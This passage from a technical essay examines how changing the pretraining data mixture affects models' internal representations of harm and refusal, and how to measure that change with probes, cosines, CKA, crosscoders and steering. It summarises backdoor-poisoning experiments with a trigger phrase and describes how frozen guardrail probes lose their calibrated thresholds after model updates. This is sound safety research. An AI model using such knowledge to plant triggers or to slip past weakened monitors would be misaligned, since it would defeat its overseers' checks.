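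### Whether the count or the frequency matters

The procedure assumes that how well a model represents a concept depends on the number of exposures, regardless of how much other text is in the training data. The best evidence for this comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents linking a trigger phrase to gibberish. At every size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If all concepts worked this way, a developer could make up for a smaller share of forum text by training on more text overall.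 At a share of 0.87%, restoring the original 2,500 exposures would take about 5.7 trillion tokens.

Longer training doesn't always help. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 invented biographies with web text. When the biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a 70-million-parameter model could recall almost none of them, even after 512 billion tokens and about 3,000 exposures to each. Its recall began to improve steadily only when their share rose above 30%. They attribute this to the model's limited capacity. Using that capacity for patterns in the web text lowers a small model's average loss more than storing rare facts does, however long training lasts.

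The two results are probably compatible. Souly and colleagues planted one simple rule, which takes little capacity to store, while the biographies contained 1.6 million separate facts. A general concept of harm may be closer to the simple rule, because it helps predict text on many subjects. Detailed knowledge of particular dangers is more like the biographies.

Gu and colleagues also found that larger models can learn a fact that appears less frequently in the training data. The required frequency falls roughly in proportion to 1/M^1.15, where M is the number of parameters. If that held from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the required frequency would fall about 200-fold. A small model used to choose a data mixture could therefore fail to learn a concept that the full-size model would learn easily from the same mixture.

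When an estimate is too low, a developer can raise the concept's frequency without restoring the whole domain. In one of Gu and colleagues' experiments, Wikipedia biographies made up 10% of the mixture. The model learned four times as many facts when they kept a random half of the biographies and showed each one twice as often. With the overall share held fixed, adding short restatements of the key facts raised the number of facts learned up to 20-fold. A developer with less room for forum text could similarly keep the threads that express the concept and drop others.

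Timing may also matter more than Merullo and colleagues' results suggest. When Souly and colleagues planted a different behaviour, switching from English to German, and then continued training on clean text, the behaviour slowly weakened. A concept's representation might also weaken if the concept appears only early in training.

### From named facts to abstract concepts

The thresholds come from facts about named things. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes linearity, because testing that would require training new models with different counts, which they could not afford. Frequent facts may also differ from rare ones in other ways, such as appearing in more varied contexts. For eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin, the correlation between frequency and linearity fell to 0.42. One reason may be that counting how often two terms appear together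 misses much of the relevant text. For example, a model can learn what a historian is from many passages that never contain the phrase "researching history".

Another difference is that the researchers measured linear relational embeddings, which map one set of activations to another, whereas a harm probe reads a single direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) covers both kinds of linear structure and describes the frequency effect as a finding about facts with a subject, a relation and an object. No published work appears to give a comparable threshold for directions that encode refusal or truthfulness.

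*LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) comes closer to abstract concepts. It studied 199 associations between a category and a feature, including physical facts such as lemons being yellow and stereotypes such as men being childish, and tested whether models adjusted each association to its context. For example, a model should give "fast" a higher probability after "Airplanes with strong engines are" than after "Airplanes are", and a lower one if the engines are broken. Across 12 models, performance had almost no correlation (between −0.08 and 0.14) with how strongly the category and feature were associated in the training documents. The study tested the models' predictions, not their activations, but it suggests that a simple co-occurrence count would be a poor guide to how well a model represents a concept that depends on context.

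To find out what kind of text helps, Mun and colleagues trained 68-million-parameter models on children's stories with added sentences about invented categories, such as "pezzdens", which are fast. Repeating the association taught the models the general rule, but a context that should have strengthened the association did so in only 3% of tests. Sentences that showed how context matters raised this to 62% but weakened the general rule. A mixture of all the sentence types scored best overall, but only slightly (51%, against 47% for repetition alone). A harm probe that has to distinguish killing a process from killing a person needs a concept that responds to context in this way. For such a concept, 1,000 varied passages may be more useful than 2,500 that repeat the same warning.

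Broad evaluative concepts seem to need little training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) tracks several probes over the first 36,000 training steps of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. A sentiment probe averaged 79% accuracy at step 2,000 and almost 98% by step 36,000. Probes could detect morally loaded words earlier than moral meanings that depend on how words combine. The study doesn't count how many examples of each concept the model saw, but ordinary text presumably contains many examples of praise and blame. Reweighting the training data is more likely to damage finer distinctions, such as when an alarming word is harmless, and counting alarming words would not reveal that damage.

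Counting direct exposures can also make a change to the data look worse than it is. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector based on the words that appear near it. In embeddings built from Wikipedia, the months form a circle in calendar order. The circle remained even after the researchers removed every co-occurrence of one month with another from the statistics. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, so the months' relations to those words were enough to recover the order. Their relations to number words, which don't vary with the season, were not enough.

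If harm works similarly, words such as "victim", "overdose" and "arrested" could help a model form the concept even in text that never calls anything harmful. The forum threads would then supply only a small part of the relevant evidence, and losing most of them might matter little. A more specialized concept would have less support from other text. For example, news and fiction often describe harm but seldom contain a patient explanation of why someone won't help with a dangerous request. A truth direction, however, may depend on which statements tend to appear together, which a count of any particular term would not measure.

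Counting passages by meaning instead of by keyword would avoid some of these problems. Mun and colleagues had a language model sort excerpts from the training data by how they expressed an association, and the model agreed with human judgments 83% of the time. A developer could use the same method to get separate counts of passages that say something is harmful, passages that explain why, and passages that use an alarming word harmlessly. The last group may be the most important to track for a harm probe, and a keyword search would wrongly count it as evidence of harm.

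## Measuring whether a representation differs between two models

An exposure count only predicts how a representation will change. After training a model on the new mixture, a developer can use several measurements to see how its representation of a concept differs from the old model's. It makes sense to start with probes, which take little compute, then compare directions and whole activation spaces, and finally change the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

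### Refitted probes

To check that the concept is still decodable, the developer trains a separate probe on each model with the same labelled prompts and compares the probes on held-out prompts. If the new model's probe does worse, the concept may have weakened, moved to another layer or become nonlinear, so the developer tries several layers before concluding that it is gone.

Accuracy on the training prompts is uninformative here, because in 4,096 dimensions a linear probe can almost always separate 450 prompts perfectly, even with random labels. Picking the best layer after seeing the results can also inflate held-out accuracy. With 100 test prompts, chance accuracy varies by about 5 points around 50%, so the best of 32 layers could reach about 60% even if none of them carried information about the labels. To measure the chance baseline, the developer shuffles the labels and repeats the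 whole procedure, including the choice of layer.

The test set should also include prompts from domains the probe wasn't trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained truth probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onward. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near zero, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. A developer who tested only plain statements at layer 6 could report that a truth direction was still present after a change in the pretraining mixture, when the probe was detecting something closer to sentence form than to truth.

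A probe that already scores 100% cannot show an improvement, and it may also miss a decline, because a concept can become much harder to separate before the probe makes its first mistake. Reblitz-Richardson's probe for moral content, for example, scored 100% at all 25 Olmo 3 checkpoints he tested. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, a probe for morally loaded words reached about 95% by step 4,000 of pretraining and then stopped improving. One solution is a harder test set. Another, used in that paper, is to add random noise to the activations and record how much it takes to push the probe's accuracy below 60%.

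That measure showed an effect of training text that accuracy did not. The experiment fine-tuned copies of an early OLMo-2 checkpoint on three texts: fables and fairy tales, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and prose by Darwin. Probe accuracy was 74% to 75% in all three cases, but the model trained on repeated statements tolerated noise of only 1.37 times the typical size of its activations, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. The gap between the repeated statements and the fables was barely larger than chance would explain. The noise also has to be scaled to the activations. In raw units, tolerance seemed to fall by about three-quarters between steps 4,000 and 36,000, but the fall disappeared after scaling.

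### Transferred probes

A transferred probe shows whether an existing monitor still works, provided that its weights, offset, input scaling, layer and prompt format all stay the same. Its score is most informative when compared with a refitted probe's score. If only the transferred probe gets worse, the representation of the concept has moved, but if both get worse, some of the information may also have been lost.

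Results can be mixed. When Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the old probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a refitted probe scored 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the loss, but they caution that the two scores do not cleanly separate the effect of movement in the representation from the effect of lost information.

AUC measures only whether harmful prompts outscore harmless ones, but a working monitor also needs a threshold. Suppose harmless prompts' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the developer sets the threshold at 2.33 so that 1% of them trigger a false alarm. If every score rises by 1 in the new model, AUC stays the same, but the false-alarm rate rises to about 9%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports this kind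 of failure in practice. Refitted probes' AUC changed by a median of no more than 0.01, but the old thresholds no longer gave the intended false-alarm rate. A simple check is to keep a set of harmless prompts and count how many exceed the threshold before and after the update. This caught 94% of the damaged cases and cleared 89% of the others.

Small losses in AUC can also matter more than they seem. The median AUC of Duan's probes for harmful prompts fell by only 0.024 across all updates, but the share of harmful prompts they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. He counted a probe as unusable if its AUC dropped below 0.70, which happened in about 14% of cases after fine-tuning and in none of the 840 cases where the update only compressed the model.

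A probe can sometimes keep working through a long stretch of pretraining. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested probes that predict a model's success on benchmark tasks, rather than probes for safety concepts. One design, trained at step 200,000 of Olmo 3's pretraining, still had an AUC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint. A second design's AUC dropped from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints, so when a probe fails to transfer, the type of probe may matter as much as the model.

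### Cosine similarity between directions

The cosine similarity of two directions v and w is

cos θ = (v · w) / (|v| |w|),

where θ is the angle between them. Unlike the entanglement measure, it keeps the sign, so opposite directions score −1. Here v and w are the harm directions of the old and new models.

The natural baseline is the cosine between two random directions, which in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√d. With 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, so 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03. By that standard, even a cosine of 0.1 looks like strong evidence of a shared direction.

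But this baseline assumes that activations vary equally in every dimension, which they don't in real models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found that a single dimension held 59% of the variance in a Qwen model and 32% in a Llama model. Directions computed from such activations nearly all lean toward that dimension, whatever concept they represent. A fairer baseline is a covariance-matched null, which uses random directions drawn with the same covariance as the model's activations. For Qwen, 5% of pairs of these random directions had a cosine above 0.995, so even a cosine of 0.99 would not have been significant at the 5% level. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation first largely fixes the problem.

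The choice of token also affects how similar random directions are. At the last token before the model's reply, where the decision to refuse can be read, activations in four models varied along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions, so random directions there typically have cosines of around 0.3 rather than 0.016.

Poor estimates of the two directions can also produce a low cosine. For each model, the developer can check the estimate by splitting the prompts into halves, computing a direction from each half and taking the cosine between them. The developer then adjusts this split-half reliability to the full number of prompts. If the result is r₁ for the old model and r₂ for the new one, the true cosine between the models' directions is roughly the measured cosine divided by √(r₁r₂). A measured cosine of 0.60 with reliabilities of 0.70 suggests a true value of about 0.86, so much of the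 apparent rotation is noise. Reblitz-Richardson used these controls on Olmo 3, comparing a cosine of 0.155 with a covariance-matched null of 0.070 and finding reliabilities of 0.99.

Even a well-measured rotation may not be specific to the concept. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". When developers turned the base models into reasoning models, these directions rotated about as much as the harm direction. The angle also doesn't reliably predict how well a probe will transfer. If rotation by an angle θ were the only problem, and the two classes formed spherical clusters of equal size, an old probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. For the reasoning models, that fraction would be 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the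 probes' output.

### Why models from different random starts need an alignment map

Raw cosine similarity makes sense for two models that branched from the same checkpoint, such as a base model and its chat version, or two copies of a half-trained model that continue on different data mixtures. The two models began with identical weights, so the 700th number in an activation had the same role in both, and further training usually changes that role gradually.

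Two models trained from different random starting weights have no such common axes. Reordering the numbers in a model's activations, and the weights that read them to match, leaves its outputs unchanged, and nothing in training favours one order over another. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) makes a similar argument that in simple networks with symmetric random starting weights, a rotated version of the same solution is equally likely. Two models with different starting weights could therefore have identical concepts of harm and a raw cosine near zero. Models that share random starting weights but train on different mixtures from the first step start with common axes, but these may drift far apart over a full training run, so it is safer to treat the models as unaligned.

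An alignment map provides common axes. The developer runs n prompts through both models and puts the activations into two tables, X and Y, with one row per prompt. After subtracting each column's average, one finds the rotation Q (reflections are allowed too) that brings the tables closest together:

min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖²_F, subject to QᵀQ = I.

The expression ‖·‖²_F is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Finding Q is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, then Q = UVᵀ. The developer then rotates the old harm direction by Q and computes the cosine similarity between the rotated direction and the new one. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, includes a similar "aligned cosine similarity".

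The map must be fitted on many prompts, none of which are used in the final test. With 450 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, most of the rotation is undetermined. The map should also be fitted without the concept's labels, because tuning it to separate harmful prompts amounts to refitting a probe. A good control is to refit the map after shuffling the pairs, so that each prompt's activations in one model are matched with a different prompt's activations in the other.

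Duan fitted such maps on unlabelled prompts to undo the effects of fine-tuning. The maps repaired all 111 failing probes he tried them on, while shuffled pairs and random rotations made the probes worse. His models shared a starting checkpoint, however, so mapping between independently trained models is a harder test.

### Similarity of whole activation spaces

The Procrustes problem also gives a distance between entire activation spaces. If X and Y are scaled so that their squared entries each add up to one, the distance is

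2 − 2‖XᵀY‖_*,

where ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. It ranges from 0 for spaces that match after rotation to 2 for spaces with nothing in common. The most widely used alternative is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which asks whether prompts that are similar in one model are also similar in the other:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F).

CKA ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means an exact match up to rotation and overall scale. Neither measure changes when the axes rotate, so neither needs an alignment map, but neither can show whether an old probe still works. In the earlier example where the harmful and harmless clusters rotated a quarter turn, CKA could be exactly 1 while the old probe did no better than chance.

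Both measures can also miss the loss of a concept, because the few directions with the most variance dominate them. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from the last layer of the language model BERT, smallest first. CKA showed a bigger difference from the original layer than between two models trained from different random starts only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, a sentiment probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%. Procrustes distance detected the change earlier, at about 85% of components deleted and 70% accuracy. The harm or refusal direction may hold very little variance; in Olmo 3, the refusal direction is in the lowest tenth.

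CKA can also be misleadingly high. For random activations that vary equally in every dimension, its average is about d/(n + d), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of prompts. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 prompts, two unrelated models would score about 0.80. Real activations vary along fewer dimensions, so their baseline is lower, but still above zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) recommends shuffling the prompts in one table many times and recomputing the score each time. Only the amount by which the real score exceeds nearly all of the shuffled scores is then counted.

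They also warn against reporting the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 such pairs, and the highest of 1,024 scores can be large by chance. They correct for this by taking the same maximum in every shuffle, but *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that this correction can reverse a trend across model sizes, because different layer pairs have different baselines. Choosing the layers in advance avoids this problem.

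Kornblith and colleagues found that image classifiers trained on different datasets had similar early layers but not similar later ones. If the same is true of language models, low CKA in the later layers would be unsurprising after a change of mixture, and would be little evidence that the representation of any particular concept had changed. Whole-space similarity is most useful as a warning of broad change, with the similarity between two models trained on the same mixture from different random starts as the baseline.

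### Crosscoders

Every probe needs labels, so the developer has to know which concept to look for. A crosscoder can find differences that nobody thought to test. It is a dictionary of features trained jointly on the activations of two or more models. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), which applies the method to models that learn a series of tasks, describes its structure. For the same input x, the crosscoder combines both models' activations, a₁ and a₂, into one list of feature strengths:

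f(x) = g(W₁a₁(x) + W₂a₂(x) + b),

where g is a nonlinear function that leaves most features at zero. It then reconstructs each model's activations from this shared list, using a separate set of output vectors for each model. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty,

λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) (|D₁,ᵢ| + |D₂,ᵢ|),

where D₁,ᵢ and D₂,ᵢ are the output vectors of feature i in the two models. If a feature is useful in only one model, the penalty pushes its vector in the other toward zero. The share |D₂,ᵢ| / (|D₁,ᵢ| + |D₂,ᵢ|) is therefore near 0 for features found only in the old model, near 1 for those found only in the new one, and near 0.5 for shared features. Because each model has its own weights, the method doesn't require common axes.

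*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open models with public training histories. It also estimated how much each feature affected the model's output at each checkpoint. One feature, which responds to the letters "ans" in words such as "vans", had 53% of its total effect at the earliest of three checkpoints and 15% at the latest. Replacing the model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions usually raised the model's loss by less than 0.2, but by around 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart in training. Crosscoders trained on those distant pairs also had more features that never activated.

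The crosscoder's main weakness for studying a safety concept is that it may have no single feature for that concept. Harm might be spread over features for weapons, fraud and self-harm, or be too rare in the training sample for the crosscoder to learn a feature for it. The sparsity penalty can also make a feature look exclusive to one model when it is only weaker in the other. Refitting a probe on prompts that activate the feature would help show whether the other model lacks the feature or represents it more weakly.

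### Causal checks

None of these measures shows whether the model still uses the concept. To test this, the developer has to change the activations while the model runs. One method, steering, adds a multiple of the harm direction to the activations on borderline requests to see how many more the model refuses. Another removes the activations' component along that direction to see whether refusals fall.

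Steering a model strongly in any direction can change its behavior, so the effect has to be compared with that of random directions of the same length. Reblitz-Richardson reports that this control overturned his earlier finding that steering Llama-3.1-8B along a harm direction flipped 23% of its replies between refusing and complying. In a later test with controls, the harm direction flipped none. Random directions of the same length flipped up to 61% of replies at one strength and 83% at a higher one, because they made the model's close decisions more random.

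The prompts should leave room for the model's behaviour to change. When he replaced activations on harmful requests with ones from harmless versions, Llama's refusal signal changed erratically because the model was already refusing 83% to 100% of the requests. The same replacement shifted the model's moral judgments consistently, so the intervention was working. The choice of layer also matters. Removing harmful content from Llama's activations weakened the refusal signal at layers 8, 12 and 14 but had no clear effect at layer 16, apparently because the decision was already fixed by then. A developer who tested only layer 16 might wrongly conclude that refusal didn't depend on harm.

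### A worked case

No published study appears to have applied all of these measures to two models pretrained on different mixtures, so the figures here are invented. A developer takes a half-trained model, continues training one copy on the old mixture and another on a mixture with more code and fewer forum posts, and gives both the same post-training. The table shows two possible outcomes. The steering tests use each model's own harm direction and requests it refuses half the time.

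| Measurement | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Old probe on old model, AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Old probe on new model, AUC | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Refitted probe on new model, AUC | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Cosine between harm directions | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Refusals after steering, old model | 80% | 80% |
| Refusals after steering, new model | 78% | 52% |
| Refusals after random steering, new model | 51% | 51% |

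In outcome A, the second model still represents harm, but the old probe no longer detects it reliably. The difference between 0.95 and 0.94 is within the sampling error, which is about 0.02 with 100 harmful and 100 harmless test prompts. The old probe's score of 0.62 is not much better than guessing, and refitting the probe recovers 97% of the drop.

The cosine is consistent with this. Tsatsos converts an AUC into the distance between the two classes, in standard deviations, using d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An AUC of 0.94 corresponds to a distance of 2.20 and an AUC of 0.62 to 0.43, so the old probe keeps about 20% of the available separation. A rotation of 79 degrees, whose cosine is about 0.2, would produce the same loss. The developer should refit the probe, set a new threshold and test both on unseen domains. Steering still raises refusals,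 so there is no sign that refusal has become detached from harm. Any tool that stores the old direction needs the new one.

If the developer had instead trained the two models from different random starts, a transferred AUC of 0.62 and a cosine near zero would be unsurprising even if the change in mixture had no effect. The developer would next fit an alignment map from the new model's activations to the old model's. If the old probe reached an AUC of 0.92 on the mapped activations, but 0.51 with a map fitted to shuffled pairs, the two models would represent harm in much the same way, in different coordinates.

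Outcome B is more dangerous because every probe measurement looks normal. The old monitor works and the direction has barely moved, but pushing activations along it raises refusals by only two points, hardly more than a random push does. Before concluding that the new model no longer relies on this direction when it refuses, the developer should repeat the test at earlier layers and with stronger pushes. Checking a second behaviour, such as the model's answer when asked whether a request is dangerous, would also help. If steering changes that answer but not the refusals, the intervention works and the link between harm and refusal has probably weakened. The developer could keep the probe as a monitor, but should not assume that refusal training on the new model will generalize as it did on the old one.

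## Adding, removing or rewriting harmful text

Most leading developers filter some harmful text out of their pretraining data (Rathi and Radford, 2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*). Developers can also leave such text in, add more of it, or rewrite it in a safer form. Experiments with these policies seem to conflict, but they changed different kinds of text. In some, models that had seen more toxic text were easier to make safe afterwards, while in others, models that had seen little dangerous text still lacked dangerous knowledge after later attempts to train it into them. Abusive forum posts are examples of harm, whereas technical papers on pathogens contain know-how that someone could misuse. A model may need the examples but be able to do without the know-how.

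### Adding toxic text

Li and colleagues argued for keeping toxic text in pretraining data, and even adding more. Rare features overlapped most in their toy transformer, so they expected that if a language model were trained only on carefully filtered text, its toxicity would be harder to suppress without side effects.

To test this, they pretrained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained two models with different random seeds for each share. They then trained a probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information between tokens, to separate toxic from harmless statements in ToxiGen. The probes were more accurate on average with 25% 4chan text than with none, by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage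 points (95% confidence interval).

That gain is small, but the number of highly accurate heads also grew, and steering depends on those. The researchers steered each model by shifting the activations of its 30 most accurate heads away from toxicity. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is the score, from 0 to 100, that the automated classifier Perspective API gave the models' responses to ToxiGen prompts. The loss on ordinary web text shows how much each method reduces general ability.

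| | Clean model, toxicity | Clean model, loss | 10% 4chan, toxicity | 10% 4chan, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

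Before any intervention, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, but after each intervention in the table it was less toxic. DPO lowered the clean model's toxicity by 2.5 points and the 4chan model's by 22. Supervised fine-tuning brought the two to nearly the same level, 39.3 for the clean model and 37.6 for the 4chan model.

Steered toxicity was lowest at around 10% 4chan text. It rose with more 4chan text but stayed below the clean model's. After DPO, toxicity was lowest at 10% or 15%, depending on the set of prompts, and was rising again by 20%.

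This is good evidence that the added text changed how the model responded to post-training. The entanglement explanation is less secure, because Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy transformer. If the toxicity direction overlapped less with other concepts in the 4chan model, steering along it should raise the loss less. But the strongest steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61 and the clean model's by only 0.28. The same setting may steer one model more strongly than the other, so it is fairer to compare them at a similar loss. The 4chan model was still much less toxic on that comparison, with a toxicity of 8.2 at a loss of 2.85 under medium steering, while the clean model had 19.8 at 2.88 under strong steering.

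The experiment also can't show which property of the 4chan text mattered. Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 constant, so the total rose from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion as they added 4chan. They compared general knowledge at equal token counts and found little difference, but didn't repeat that check for the probes or the steering. The posts came from the site's "politically incorrect" board, which probably mentions ethnic and religious minorities far more often than C4 does. ToxiGen's toxic statements are about such groups too. A comparison with an equal amount of polite forum text on the same subjects would have separated the effects of toxicity and topic.

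The 10% figure also can't be assumed to apply to larger corpora. In the experiment, 10% was about 2.2 billion tokens of 4chan. In the 5.93-trillion-token Olmo 3 mixture, it would be 593 billion tokens, and 2.2 billion tokens would be only 0.04%. A large web corpus probably contains enough toxic text even after ordinary filtering if a model needs a certain number of exposures, as the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues might suggest, but it may not if the model needs a certain share.

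An experiment with image generators gives some evidence that the share of harmful data matters more than the number of harmful examples. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same text-to-image model on datasets with different amounts of unsafe imagery, then tested it mostly with prompts designed to elicit unsafe pictures. With 96,000 unsafe images among 8 million, 20.6% of its outputs were unsafe, compared with 26.2% when the same 96,000 were among 1 million. When the researchers kept the share at 1.2%, datasets of 1 million and 8 million images gave similar results. However, the experiment measured how often a model produces harmful content, and its ability to recognize such content may depend on exposure differently.

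### Removing toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, had already found that models trained on text heavily filtered for toxicity produced the least toxic language but were the worst at identifying it, even after every model had been fine-tuned on labelled examples. They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and The Pile. For some versions of C4, they removed every document that Perspective API scored above a toxicity threshold. The strictest threshold removed 39% of the corpus.

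Part of the decline could come from having less text to learn from, since the strictest filter also lowered scores on unrelated question answering by an average of 2.7%. But that can't be the whole explanation, because when Longpre and colleagues instead removed the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores, the resulting model identified toxic language better than any other, including the one trained on the full corpus.

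They also removed domains from The Pile, one at a time. The table shows the percentage change in each score compared with a model trained on all the domains.

| Domain removed | Share of data | Identifying toxicity | Generating toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 26.9% | −1.9% | −2.1% |
| OpenWeb pages | 6.9% | −1.5% | −5.2% |
| Books | 6.9% | −1.3% | −6.2% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.4% | +4.2% |
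| Social text | 1.2% | +0.1% | +0.4% |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | +0.2% | +0.6% |

Removing books worsened toxicity identification more than removing nearly three times as much code and mathematics. Books contain a lot of profanity, sexual content and descriptions of cruelty. Removing the small social domain had little effect, which is weak evidence that developers can cut forum posts without making toxicity identification much worse.

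The differences are small, though, and each row describes one training run. Toxic generation fell by 6.2% when books were left out of the training data, but most of that fall comes from a single measure of bias, which dropped from 4.6 to 4.0, each with a stated error of about 0.7. The tests involved insults and prejudice, so they also would not reveal damage to finer distinctions.

A filter that doesn't target toxicity can still affect it. Longpre and colleagues tried a quality filter that kept text resembling Wikipedia, books and selected websites. The model trained on the filtered text was about 2% better at identifying toxicity, but it also generated more toxic text. A developer who changes only a quality threshold should therefore still check the safety concepts.

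None of these experiments measured activations. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole network, so the results are weaker evidence about the representations that pretraining produced than a probe on the frozen model would be. But the models trained on filtered text still did worse after fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning can make up for a weak representation.

### Removing dangerous know-how

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered by subject rather than by style of language. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about biology that could contribute to weapons. Their stricter filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a specialist word list, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In the last 50 billion tokens, a milder version kept flagged documents that a classifier labelled harmless.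 The researchers repeated a little of the filtered data so that every model saw the same number of tokens, which avoids a weakness of the 4chan experiment.

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge. Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer got 46% of the questions right. So they also had the models rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their other abilities showed no clear decline.

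The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models withstood fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards could. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that the missing information is the only reason for this resistance.

These results measure what the models know and don't show what happened to their internal concepts. O'Brien and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied the mechanisms behind this kind of ignorance. They also skipped instruction tuning, so the experiment can't show whether a filtered model would learn to refuse dangerous requests. One indirect hint about the models' concepts is that the filtered models could use a passage containing the answer when the prompt included one. They could evidently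 still follow text on the subject but lacked particular facts. Filtering therefore offers little protection when a model can search the web.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study at Anthropic, found a smaller effect. The researchers trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, one model with and one without text that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance. Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly.

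A developer can't rely on a filter's test accuracy alone, and has to train a model on the filtered text and examine the result. In one study, the classifier that did best on a labelled test set was a large model following written instructions. But when the team used it to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting models had slightly more knowledge of weapons than models trained on unfiltered text. The test documents were synthetic and probably differed from real web pages.

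OpenAI also filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of the pretraining data for an open-weight model, according to a model card that Fortune (2025) quoted. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues looked at several companies' statements about such filters and found no precise account of what the companies had removed or how they had judged the effect.

The filtering experiment most informative about refusal training used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, trying to remove medicine while keeping biology. They compared filtering whole documents with filtering individual tokens, which either leaves medical words in the text without training the model to predict them or replaces them with a placeholder. Token filtering is more precise because a useful biology article may contain only a few sentences of medical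 advice.

Token filtering worked far better in the largest models. When placeholders replaced the filtered tokens, the model's loss on medical text was no lower than that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The models also scored near chance on medical exam questions, without a noticeable decline in biology or other subjects.

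Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering generalized from refusal training on medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. They had expected that a model might need to know a subject to refuse questions about it properly, but the result shows that removing that knowledge doesn't necessarily make refusal harder to teach. Medical questions are mostly harmless, though, and a model could learn to refuse them without a concept of harm, by recognizing the topic or even just that the text is unfamiliar.

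### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

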